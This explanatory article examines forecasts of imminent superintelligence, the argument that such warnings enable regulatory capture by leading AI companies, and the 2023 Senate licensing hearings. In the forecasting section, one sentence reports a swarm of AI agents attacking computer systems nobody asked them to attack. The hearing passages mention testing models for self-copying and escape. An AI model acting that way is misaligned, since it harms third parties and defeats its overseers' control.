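# Claims of imminent superintelligence in AI policy debates and the regulatory capture argument

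## What is claimed about superintelligence and what lawmakers can do about it

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since 2023, company heads, researchers and politicians have told lawmakers that it may be only years away. Some cite this prospect to argue for strict rules on the most advanced systems, while others cite it to argue for fewer rules or public support for the industry. Critics reply that the claim mainly serves the leading AI companies, which could shape rules that hold back their rivals or could avoid stronger rules. They call this regulatory capture, meaning a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers.

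Whether the criticism is fair in a given case depends on what the speaker meant by superintelligence, how soon they expected it, and who would have paid for the policy they wanted.

### Superintelligence, AGI and recursive self-improvement

Definitions vary by speaker, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) generally means AI that matches humans at most intellectual or economically valuable work. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, describes superintelligence as AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he uses it for a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Such a model could work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and its owner could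 run millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. By the definitions above, that is superintelligence or very close to it.

The US government has since given the word a second meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). More than two months later, some agencies still used the old term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). "Super intelligence" in a federal document may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot, but the dispute over what is imminent concerns the older meaning.

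Recursive self-improvement is the main reason people give for expecting superintelligence soon. AI does the research that produces a more capable AI, which then does the next round of research faster or better, so progress may accelerate. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence.

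AI companies have begun to offer data to support claims of imminent superintelligence. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. It also reported that in March 2024 Claude models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later they could complete tasks that take 12 hours. But the company wrote "We are not there yet" and acknowledged that Claude remained much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company has an interest in how readers interpret it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, saw "some marketing" in the piece alongside "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

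Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. The two statements are compatible only because the term can mean anything from AI speeding up human researchers, which already happens, to each model designing and training its successor without people. A lawmaker who hears that recursive self-improvement has begun should ask how much of the work people still do.

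### How near, in 2023 and in 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders thought it "conceivable" that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. On 19 February 2026 Altman told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He added that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He also cautioned that the timeline was uncertain (Deepali, *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

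So the predicted date moved about five years earlier in under three years. The comparison is rough because "expert skill in most domains" and "early versions of true superintelligence" are different milestones, and both statements are hedged.

Amodei's January 2026 forecast was also hedged. He wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or "considerably further out". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his stronger, conditional version: if the exponential trend continues, which he called uncertain, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years at most. That claim depends mostly on the trend continuing. In its June piece, Anthropic listed ways the trend could stall, including shortages of energy and chips or the need for a kind of research judgement that more computing power does not produce, though it thought a stall unlikely.

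The chatbots of 2023 are a poor basis for judging these forecasts. By the end of 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) also described a spate of hacks in which attackers used AI or were suspected of using it. In one incident that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's own agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

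### Warning, promise and race

People use the same forecast of imminent superintelligence to support different requests. Some use it as a warning to argue for rules, but how alarming the warning sounds does not reliably indicate how strict a rule they want. In January 2026, Amodei urged US policymakers to treat powerful AI as possibly "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (Fortune, 2026). Yet he asked only for transparency rules, controls on chip exports to China, and otherwise "limited rules" until evidence justified stronger ones. OpenAI had asked for more in 2023, when it expected superintelligence to take longer. It proposed an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, with power to inspect AI systems and restrict their deployment.

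Used as a promise, the claim is an argument for government to help or keep out of the way. On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accompanying White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact of voluntary controls signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump called it "morally binding". A president can make this promise without predicting a date, because it can be about today's AI, which the new official vocabulary calls "super intelligence".

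The third use is to warn that a rival country, in practice nearly always China, might build superintelligence first, which makes anything that slows domestic companies look dangerous. This argument can justify lighter rules at home, but it can equally justify heavier restrictions on what companies sell abroad. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but also asked for a slower pace and for the United States to maintain its export controls. The essay opens with the diseases AI might help to cure, so it contains all three uses, which is why it is safer to classify the uses than the speakers.

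### The policy instruments

Eight policy instruments recur in these debates. Who bears their costs matters to the capture argument because an expense that a large company can easily afford may stop a small one. Economists call this a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or rule that new competitors must overcome and that established firms have already met or can easily bear.

| Instrument | What it does | Whom it burdens |
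|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Forbids building or releasing certain models without a government permit | It burdens every developer of a covered model, and newcomers most, because they need the permit before the model earns anything. |
| Compute threshold | Attaches legal duties to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation | It burdens companies that can afford very large training runs and spares the rest. |
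| Transparency duties | Require developers to publish safety plans, test results or reports of incidents | They cost covered developers staff time and some secrecy, usually less than a permit would. |
| Outside testing | Gives officials or independent evaluators access to a model | It burdens developers through delay and through the exposure of confidential work. |
| Liability | Makes companies pay for harm that their models cause | It burdens developers and the businesses that use their models, and weighs most on those without large reserves or insurance. |
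| Preemption | Lets a federal law override state laws on the same subject | It burdens states, which lose the power to legislate, and residents who relied on the state rules. |
| Export controls | Restrict sales of advanced chips or other technology to certain countries | They cost chipmakers sales and deprive foreign developers of supplies. |
| Bans | Forbid a class of AI system altogether | They burden frontier developers and their investors first, since those companies are closest to building it. |

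Details such as the compute threshold can change these burdens considerably. Developers can estimate how many arithmetic operations it will take to train a model before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. That makes computation a convenient trigger for a law, but it is only a proxy for danger. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses models it was meant to cover. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because smaller firms can then afford enough computation to cross the threshold. OpenAI's 2023 proposal called for international inspection above a threshold of capability or computation. Companies and open-source projects below it would be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". Whether such a plan exempts small competitors or covers them depends on where the threshold is set.

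Proposals for outside testing vary just as much. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that in his June 2026 order, Trump asked for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Amodei would go further on the type of access, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors do.

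The effect of a preemption clause depends on the rest of the bill. A federal law that overrides state laws but imposes strict duties of its own may leave companies with more obligations than before, while one with weak duties or none lets them escape regulation.

### Who takes part in the debate

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable current AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They do not lobby as a bloc. Amodei called the White House accord only "a start" when it was signed, and Basu describes him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has also warned that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to let society be handed over to AI.

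Start-ups and their investors worry instead about compliance costs. Many start-ups build products on other companies' models or train smaller ones, and a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small budget, so they have a reason to distrust rules based on predictions of superintelligence. Some also profit from those predictions. The technology analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large seed rounds (a company's first outside funding) went to AI start-ups working on recursive self-improvement.

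Open-weight developers release models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They cannot recall a released model or see what users do with it, so a law that holds the developer responsible for later misuse is especially burdensome for them. Both start-ups and frontier developers can publish weights, so this category overlaps with the others.

Safety organisations concentrate on existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Their best-known early intervention was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures. Many of these campaigners are among the companies' harshest opponents, although critics often group them with the companies because both talk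 about superintelligence. In November 2026 Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the 14-day offer, Häggström, who wants the car to stop, revised the second figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

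Some researchers and campaigners focus on present harms, including discrimination by automated systems, the treatment of workers, environmental damage and the concentration of power. Several of them attacked the 2023 letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while the industry was already hurting people. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the quarrel to one disagreement. People on the safety side generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control, while those on the other side see almost no chance of this in the foreseeable future. Yet the paper argues that the picture of two camps is a caricature. Both sides distrust the technology companies and support many of the same policy proposals. The paper finds that people are still divided on some questions, including whether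 AI companies benefit when attention turns to existential risk.

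## The argument that such warnings profit established AI companies

Critics can accuse AI companies of profiting from talk of superintelligence in a single sentence, but the accusation combines several claims, and some are much easier to support than others. In full, it goes like this:

1. Leading AI companies tell lawmakers that superintelligence is near and dangerous.
2. Lawmakers who believe them adopt rules for advanced AI that they would not otherwise have adopted, and the companies help to shape those rules.
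3. Relative to their size, smaller companies and open-weight developers pay more for these rules than the leading companies do.
4. The leading companies gain more from their rivals' difficulties than they spend on complying.
5. The public loses more from weaker competition than it gains from the rules.
6. Therefore, the warnings lead to regulatory capture.

Altman, Amodei and others have made the statements in premise 1, usually with hedges. The other premises concern lawmakers, markets and public welfare, and the argument depends on all of them. The premises do not imply that the warnings are false or that the companies disbelieve them, although some critics draw these conclusions.

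### Why an industry might ask for rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his view, an industry with enough political power to get something from the government would ask for rules instead of money because a subsidy would attract new companies to share it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains with the companies already there. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

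A rule can restrict competition without mentioning it. By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which had an obvious public purpose because heavy trucks damage roads. But railways were losing freight to trucks and used these limits against them. Concern for the roads cannot explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

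Stigler also compared truck weight limits across 48 states. They were looser where farms had many trucks, where the railways' average haul was long (so that trucks threatened them less) and where the roads were better. A legislature that cared only about its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones, so these data show that the public interest influenced the limits alongside the railways' interests. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler overclaimed, and on this evidence the criticism is fair. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture", which later writers attached to his article.

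Politicians cannot easily tell voters that they are protecting an industry from competition, so they need a better reason. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains that they get it from groups that support the same laws on moral grounds. Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported these laws because closed bars sent them customers, and the two groups did not need to like each other or meet.

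Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that profit-seekers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not a ban on drinking it. He also described companies that made the moral case themselves for policies that profited them. When members of Congress challenged the subsidy for corn-based ethanol in the late 1990s, corn growers began to promote ethanol as a remedy for global warming, and the subsidy survived.

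The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, applies Yandle's theory to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison fits campaigners who want licences or mandatory tests, which a large company might tolerate or even welcome. It fits less well those who want to halt the development of more capable AI, because the leading companies would lose most from a halt.

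A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Yandle's example is the northern spotted owl, which lives in the forests of the Pacific Northwest. In the early 1990s the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the owl. But the government also closed more than five million acres of federal forest, on which other loggers depended. Timber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings rose 81% to $86.6 million. The company also employed biologists to look for owls outside its own timberland.

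Premise 4 is true only if AI companies, like Weyerhaeuser, gain more profit from higher prices and from their rivals' former customers than they spend on compliance.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A large developer expects revenue of $10 billion next year, and a start-up expects $20 million from its first model. Lawmakers consider requiring every developer to write a safety plan, test its models and report incidents, at a cost of $5 million a year whatever the developer's size. They also consider an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, and several kinds of licence that take six months to obtain. Ignoring application fees, the costs as a share of annual revenue are:

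| Rule | Large developer | Start-up | Who gains an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan, tests and reports for everyone | 0.05% | 25% | The large developer |
| The same, with the revenue exemption | 0.05% | Nothing | The start-up, slightly |
| Licence for every new model | 2.5% | 50% | The large developer |
| Licence for only the most capable models | 2.5% | Nothing | The start-up |
| Licence for every new model, if the developer can monitor its use and withdraw it | 2.5%, or no release if it publishes the weights | 50%, or no release if it publishes the weights | Closed developers of any size |

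The first row supports premise 3, and real industries show the same pattern. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small ones can, and the costs of the 2010 US banking reforms led many smaller banks to close or sell.

But a large difference in burden does not guarantee the large developer a profit. Suppose the start-up closes and customers who provided $10 million, half its revenue, move to the large developer. If half of that $10 million is profit, the large developer gains $5 million, the same amount it spends on complying. To gain much more than it spends, it would need several such closures, or the closure of one start-up that would have grown into a serious rival. It might also lose a customer, if the start-up had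 built on one of its models. And the rule gives it no advantage over other large developers, whose burden is just as trivial, so the rule would do little for OpenAI if its main worry is Google.

With the exemption, only larger companies pay, so the advantage shifts to the start-up, though the large developer pays only 0.05% of its revenue, too little to change much. Companies just above the exemption threshold do worst, because one with revenue of $510 million pays about 1% of it, some twenty times the large developer's share. Lawmakers often favour small firms in this way. Stigler himself noted that under the original US oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8%.

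How long an exemption protects small companies depends on how lawmakers define it. A fixed threshold for models can come to cover smaller companies, so *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. Under the revenue exemption in the example, the start-up pays nothing until it earns $500 million, however powerful its models become.

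A licence can impose a much larger cost because it delays sales. The start-up has nothing else to sell, so a six-month wait costs it half its expected revenue. The large developer keeps selling its older models and loses only the extra sales the new one would have brought, assumed here to be $250 million, or 25 times the start-up's loss. The delay hurts the start-up more, but the large developer still has a strong reason to oppose the licence. If only the most capable models need a licence, the start-up can release its smaller model at once and compete for six months against an older product.

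The last row divides companies by how they release their models, because a closed developer can meet the condition and an open-weight developer generally cannot. Ball notes that anyone with the weights can also remove a model's other safeguards, often with little computing power. The rule would therefore stop even a very rich open-weight developer. Closed companies would benefit, but that does not show that the rule is bad. If a model could cause grave harm and nobody could recall it, a regulator with no ties to industry might impose the same condition. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed their additional risks, but he expected this could change.

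Critics often skip premise 5. Writing about drug and bank rules, Peltzman argued that a rule can do more good than harm and still weaken competition. If the $5 million safety plan prevents one serious disaster, the public may be much better off even though the start-up closes.

### When influence produces weak rules or none

In the argument so far, the companies want strict rules. Many critics allege nearly the opposite, that companies use their influence to keep rules weak, voluntary or absent. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture. They point out that companies can agree on it more easily than on barriers to entry, because lower regulatory costs benefit the whole industry, while a barrier to entry helps some companies and hurts others.

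Later in the same book, Moss and Carpenter write that the older view that powerful firms secure barriers to entry through regulation is increasingly hard to reconcile with the facts, partly because regulators that oversee a single industry have become less common. This is less reassuring for AI, since a dedicated AI regulator would oversee a single industry, like the agencies Stigler had in mind.

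Warnings about superintelligence could lead to weaker rules, and one explanation is that they make AI companies indispensable as advisers. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, government concern about existential risk strengthened officials' ties with the industry, and most of the resulting measures were voluntary and industry-led. Companies such as Scale AI helped set standards for testing models at the British and American AI safety institutes.

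Regulators can also benefit companies through preemption. Carpenter and Moss describe how two federal banking regulators used it in the 1990s and early 2000s to exempt the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws.

Even a weak rule can be useful to an industry. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that created the federal railway regulator. He wrote that the regulator satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected the regulator to do.

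A weak safety rule may also lead to less investment in safety than no rule at all. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* presents a mathematical model in which one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak rule has this effect when it is aimed mainly at the company that adapts the system. A well-designed rule that covers both companies can leave both better off. The result is theoretical, since there were few real AI safety rules to study, but it gives lawmakers a reason to be suspicious when a developer proposes placing the legal duties on its customers.

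Experts seem to worry more about weak rules than strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, most of whom feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles about the EU's AI law and three international summits, and identified 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. These cases are reports of companies trying to exert influence, and they do not show how often the companies changed a policy.

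### Why AI safety rules are exposed to capture

Officials need the companies' help because developers know the most about how their models work, and regulators cannot easily check developers' claims without access to those models. The dangers in question also lie mostly in the future. A drug regulator can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, but there are no past cases to test a rule about superintelligence against. Officials depend more on the companies' forecasts when they have less evidence of their own.

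The companies also have more reason to take part. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that a badly designed technology law can bring large benefits to a few companies while spreading its costs thinly across everyone else. Those companies will pay lobbyists to influence the law, and most citizens will never hear of it. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should seldom write laws for a specific technology and should instead rely on general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which no single industry designed.

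General law would be harder for AI companies to capture. But courts usually award compensation after someone has suffered harm, and warnings about superintelligence concern harm that could be irreversible. Dickinson's solution will therefore seem too slow to people who take those warnings seriously and attractive to people who don't, so it cannot settle the dispute about how likely the danger is.

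### How to tell capture from ordinary influence

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as requiring both harm to the public interest and industry influence that causes it. A bad law that no company sought is therefore not capture, and neither is a good law that a company persuaded lawmakers to pass. Some industry influence is desirable, because officials need to understand what they are regulating.

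Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard because they also require intent. Suppose a legislative committee deletes the revenue exemption from the example above. To show capture by this standard, a critic would first have to define the public interest specifically enough that someone could prove the critic wrong. The critic might argue that companies earning less than $500 million cannot build models dangerous enough to justify the cost. If so, deleting the exemption would move the policy away from the public interest. The critic would still need evidence that the large developer deliberately sought the deletion and that its efforts plausibly helped cause it.

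Showing that a company had a motive or that it benefited is not enough to establish regulatory capture. Nearly every rule makes someone better off, so, as the economist Roger Noll warned, a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". The risk of wrongly finding capture is greater when critics can choose between two versions of the argument. They can call a strict AI law a barrier to entry, a weak law corrosive capture, and the absence of a law a victory for lobbyists. Unless they say beforehand what a good law would contain, no outcome could count against their argument.

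Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring the public interest by existing statutes, so that capture occurs when an industry leads an agency away from what the legislature intended. That works when a law already exists, but many AI disputes are about what the law should say. Carpenter and Moss admit that the strict standard also misses some real cases. Much lobbying happens in private, so a lack of proof may only mean that nobody kept a record or released it.

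Proof of capture does not always justify abolishing a rule. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" if industry influence has made a rule less useful but the public is still better off with it. They call it "strong" if the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. A critic who shows that OpenAI or Anthropic won a favourable clause has made a case for changing that clause, but needs a further argument for repealing the whole law.

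### Motives and truth

A company's financial interest in a warning can make the warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it does not make the warning false or show that the danger is unreal. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and, because warnings are profitable, 80% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the company's warning should raise the lawmaker's estimate to only 22%. A warning from an independent expert, who would also warn 90% of the time if the danger were real but only 20% of the time if it were not, should raise the estimate to 53%.

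A warning deserves more weight if acting on it would cost the speaker money, or if the speaker gave it before having anything to gain. I. J. Good described runaway machine intelligence in 1965, half a century before OpenAI existed. AI companies therefore did not invent the idea to sell products or discourage competitors, though Good could still have been wrong.

People can also be sincere and still profit. Yandle's Baptists meant what they said, and the bootleggers' profits did not change whether Sunday drinking was harmful. The corn growers cited global warming to protect their subsidy, but the planet was still warming. Whether ethanol was a good remedy was a separate question. Similarly, a lawmaker can accept an AI company's warning and reject the rule it proposes.

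People who allege capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of them, citing statements by, among others, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was releasing open-weight models. The investor David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025 while he was the White House's AI adviser. An investor who wants fewer rules gains if voters think every rule is a trick by a large competitor. These interests do not refute the accusation, just as OpenAI's interests do not refute its warnings. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, observed that challengers to the biggest companies were themselves asking the government to intervene.

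### What to ask about each case

Each policy fight requires answers to four questions:

- **What did the speaker claim?** A forecast of superintelligence within two years is different from a warning about models already on sale, and a hedged forecast is different from a confident one.
- **What did they ask for?** The thresholds, exemptions and licence conditions matter more than general support for "regulation", because a company can support the principle and lobby against the clause that would affect it.
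- **Who would have gained or lost?** This includes companies that took no part in the debate, and members of the public who would have been safer with the rule or paid higher prices because of it.
- **What did lawmakers decide?** If they rejected a company's proposal, the company may have tried to capture them, but it did not succeed. If they adopted it, a critic still has to show that the company's influence made the difference and that the public was worse off.

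## The 2023 Senate hearings and the proposal to license AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. A licence is a barrier to entry, so critics took the request as evidence that OpenAI was using fear of superintelligence against its competitors. Congress never created the agency, and two years later Altman opposed the idea.

### From the pause letter to the Senate

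The year's first demand for government action came from outside the leading companies, in the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter gave no date for superintelligence, but it called current systems "human-competitive" at general tasks and asked whether people should build minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It called on labs to pause for six months and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. It also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, and liability for harm.

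The proposed pause would have hurt OpenAI most, because it applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4. All other developers could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4. Elon Musk, who signed the letter calling for the pause, founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023.

On 16 May, Altman responded to the letter calling for a pause in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hendrix published a rush transcript that day (*Transcript*, 2023). Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He thought audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of a set length. The senators had little interest in a pause either. Cory Booker said nobody would stop because "this thing is a race". Even Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist testifying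 beside Altman, said he had signed the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back the release of untested systems to a hundred million people, but did not insist on stopping the research.

Nobody at the hearing forecast superintelligence within a few years. Altman said the road to AGI "may take a long time", and later that much more capable systems were "maybe not, not super far" away. Marcus guessed that AGI was 50 years away, but he thought AI capable of substantially improving itself could arrive in two years or in 20.

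The senators had trouble getting Altman to describe the danger. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs until Marcus remarked that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but did not mention extinction.

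### What the licence would have covered

In his opening statement, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was slightly weaker. In it he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", and a company that registers only has to tell the government what it is doing.

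Sam Altman gave more detail about his licensing proposal as senators questioned him. He agreed with Lindsey Graham that the proposed agency should be able to take a licence away. He told John Kennedy that models would have to pass tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and that independent experts would check the results. When Mazie Hirono asked how anyone could license such a vast technology, he replied that the scheme was for systems approaching AGI, "not for what these models are capable of today".

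Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the licensing threshold would be. Altman said the easiest approach was to base it on the amount of computation used in training, and the agency could raise or lower the threshold as methods improved. He preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents and persuading or manipulating people.

The second example fits badly with what he had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing he had called the ability of "these models to manipulate, to persuade" one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. If existing models could already do that, GPT-4 might have needed a licence under his own criterion. He left the choice of abilities to Congress, so it is unclear exactly which models would have needed a licence.

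When Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman raised the danger of rules that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. As he described it, the proposal resembles the licence for only the most capable models in the worked example above, which gave the start-up the advantage. The companies likely to lose out were those just reaching the frontier.

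Some of Altman's other answers gave critics more support for the regulatory capture argument. When Booker asked about the concentration of AI in a few companies, Altman saw danger in it but also a benefit, because the government would have fewer developers to watch. When Kennedy asked who could run the new agency, Altman offered to send recommendations.

Several people at the hearing raised the risk of capture. Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal feared that companies would "run circles" around an agency without enough money and scientists. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, which would have put many duties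 on the businesses using a model.

Still, the law firm Pillsbury named four senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing: Graham, Welch, Booker and Dick Durbin. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He did not know that OpenAI was also lobbying the EU for lighter requirements under its AI law. That lobbying became public a month later.

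### Two statements in May

Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published its proposal for an international agency to inspect superintelligence projects. Companies would begin by following the agency's rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, or that governments might merge existing efforts into one project. It judged the risks of existing systems to be "commensurate with other Internet technologies". Like Altman's answer to Hirono, the proposal favored strict rules for future models and ordinary rules for the products OpenAI was selling.

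On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. IT Brew (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed.

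The sentence contained no date or specific policy proposal. People with different aims could easily sign it, so their signatures are poor evidence of what rules any of them wanted.

### The July hearing

On 25 July the same subcommittee heard Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the official record of the hearing. Amodei made the year's most precisely dated prediction, which concerned biological weapons. Anthropic and biosecurity experts had studied the matter for six months and found that existing AI could supply some of the missing steps in making such a weapon, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI would supply all of them. He classed threats from fully autonomous AI as long-term and gave no date for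 them in his opening statement.

His forecast has held up fairly well. In May 2025, 22 months later, Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone build such a weapon. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it did not find that the model could supply every step.

Bengio said he and other leading researchers now thought human-level AI could arrive "within a few years or decades". He said the shorter timeline, "say, 5 years", worried him most. Russell said many researchers saw AGI "on the horizon", but he considered language models only one part of what it would require.

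The two academics asked for more than the company did. Bengio wanted licences for people and organisations working on powerful AI. Russell supported licensing and a national agency. He also wanted a compulsory off switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and government recalls of systems that broke the rules. Amodei did not ask for a licence in his opening statement, but he said new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before public release, including tests by outside parties and government experts. Such a rule would work much like a licence if a company could not sell its model until it passed.

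Asked about election interference, Bengio also warned that anyone could cheaply retrain a published model to spread disinformation. He said an immediate remedy was to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models", the request that open-weight developers had most reason to fear. He added that governments could act because few companies were able to train such models.

### The charge that fear was a weapon against open models

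The accusations peaked at the end of October, days before a British summit on AI safety. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded the research team Google Brain and ran a fund that builds AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers, and he singled out licensing as a terrible idea. Ng did not reject all regulation, but he thought no regulation would be better than what many governments were preparing.

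Writing to Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, on the social network X, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition, and that if the lobbyists succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. On 31 October LeCun and Ng joined more than 70 signatories of a statement organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The statement argued that openness makes AI safer and that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

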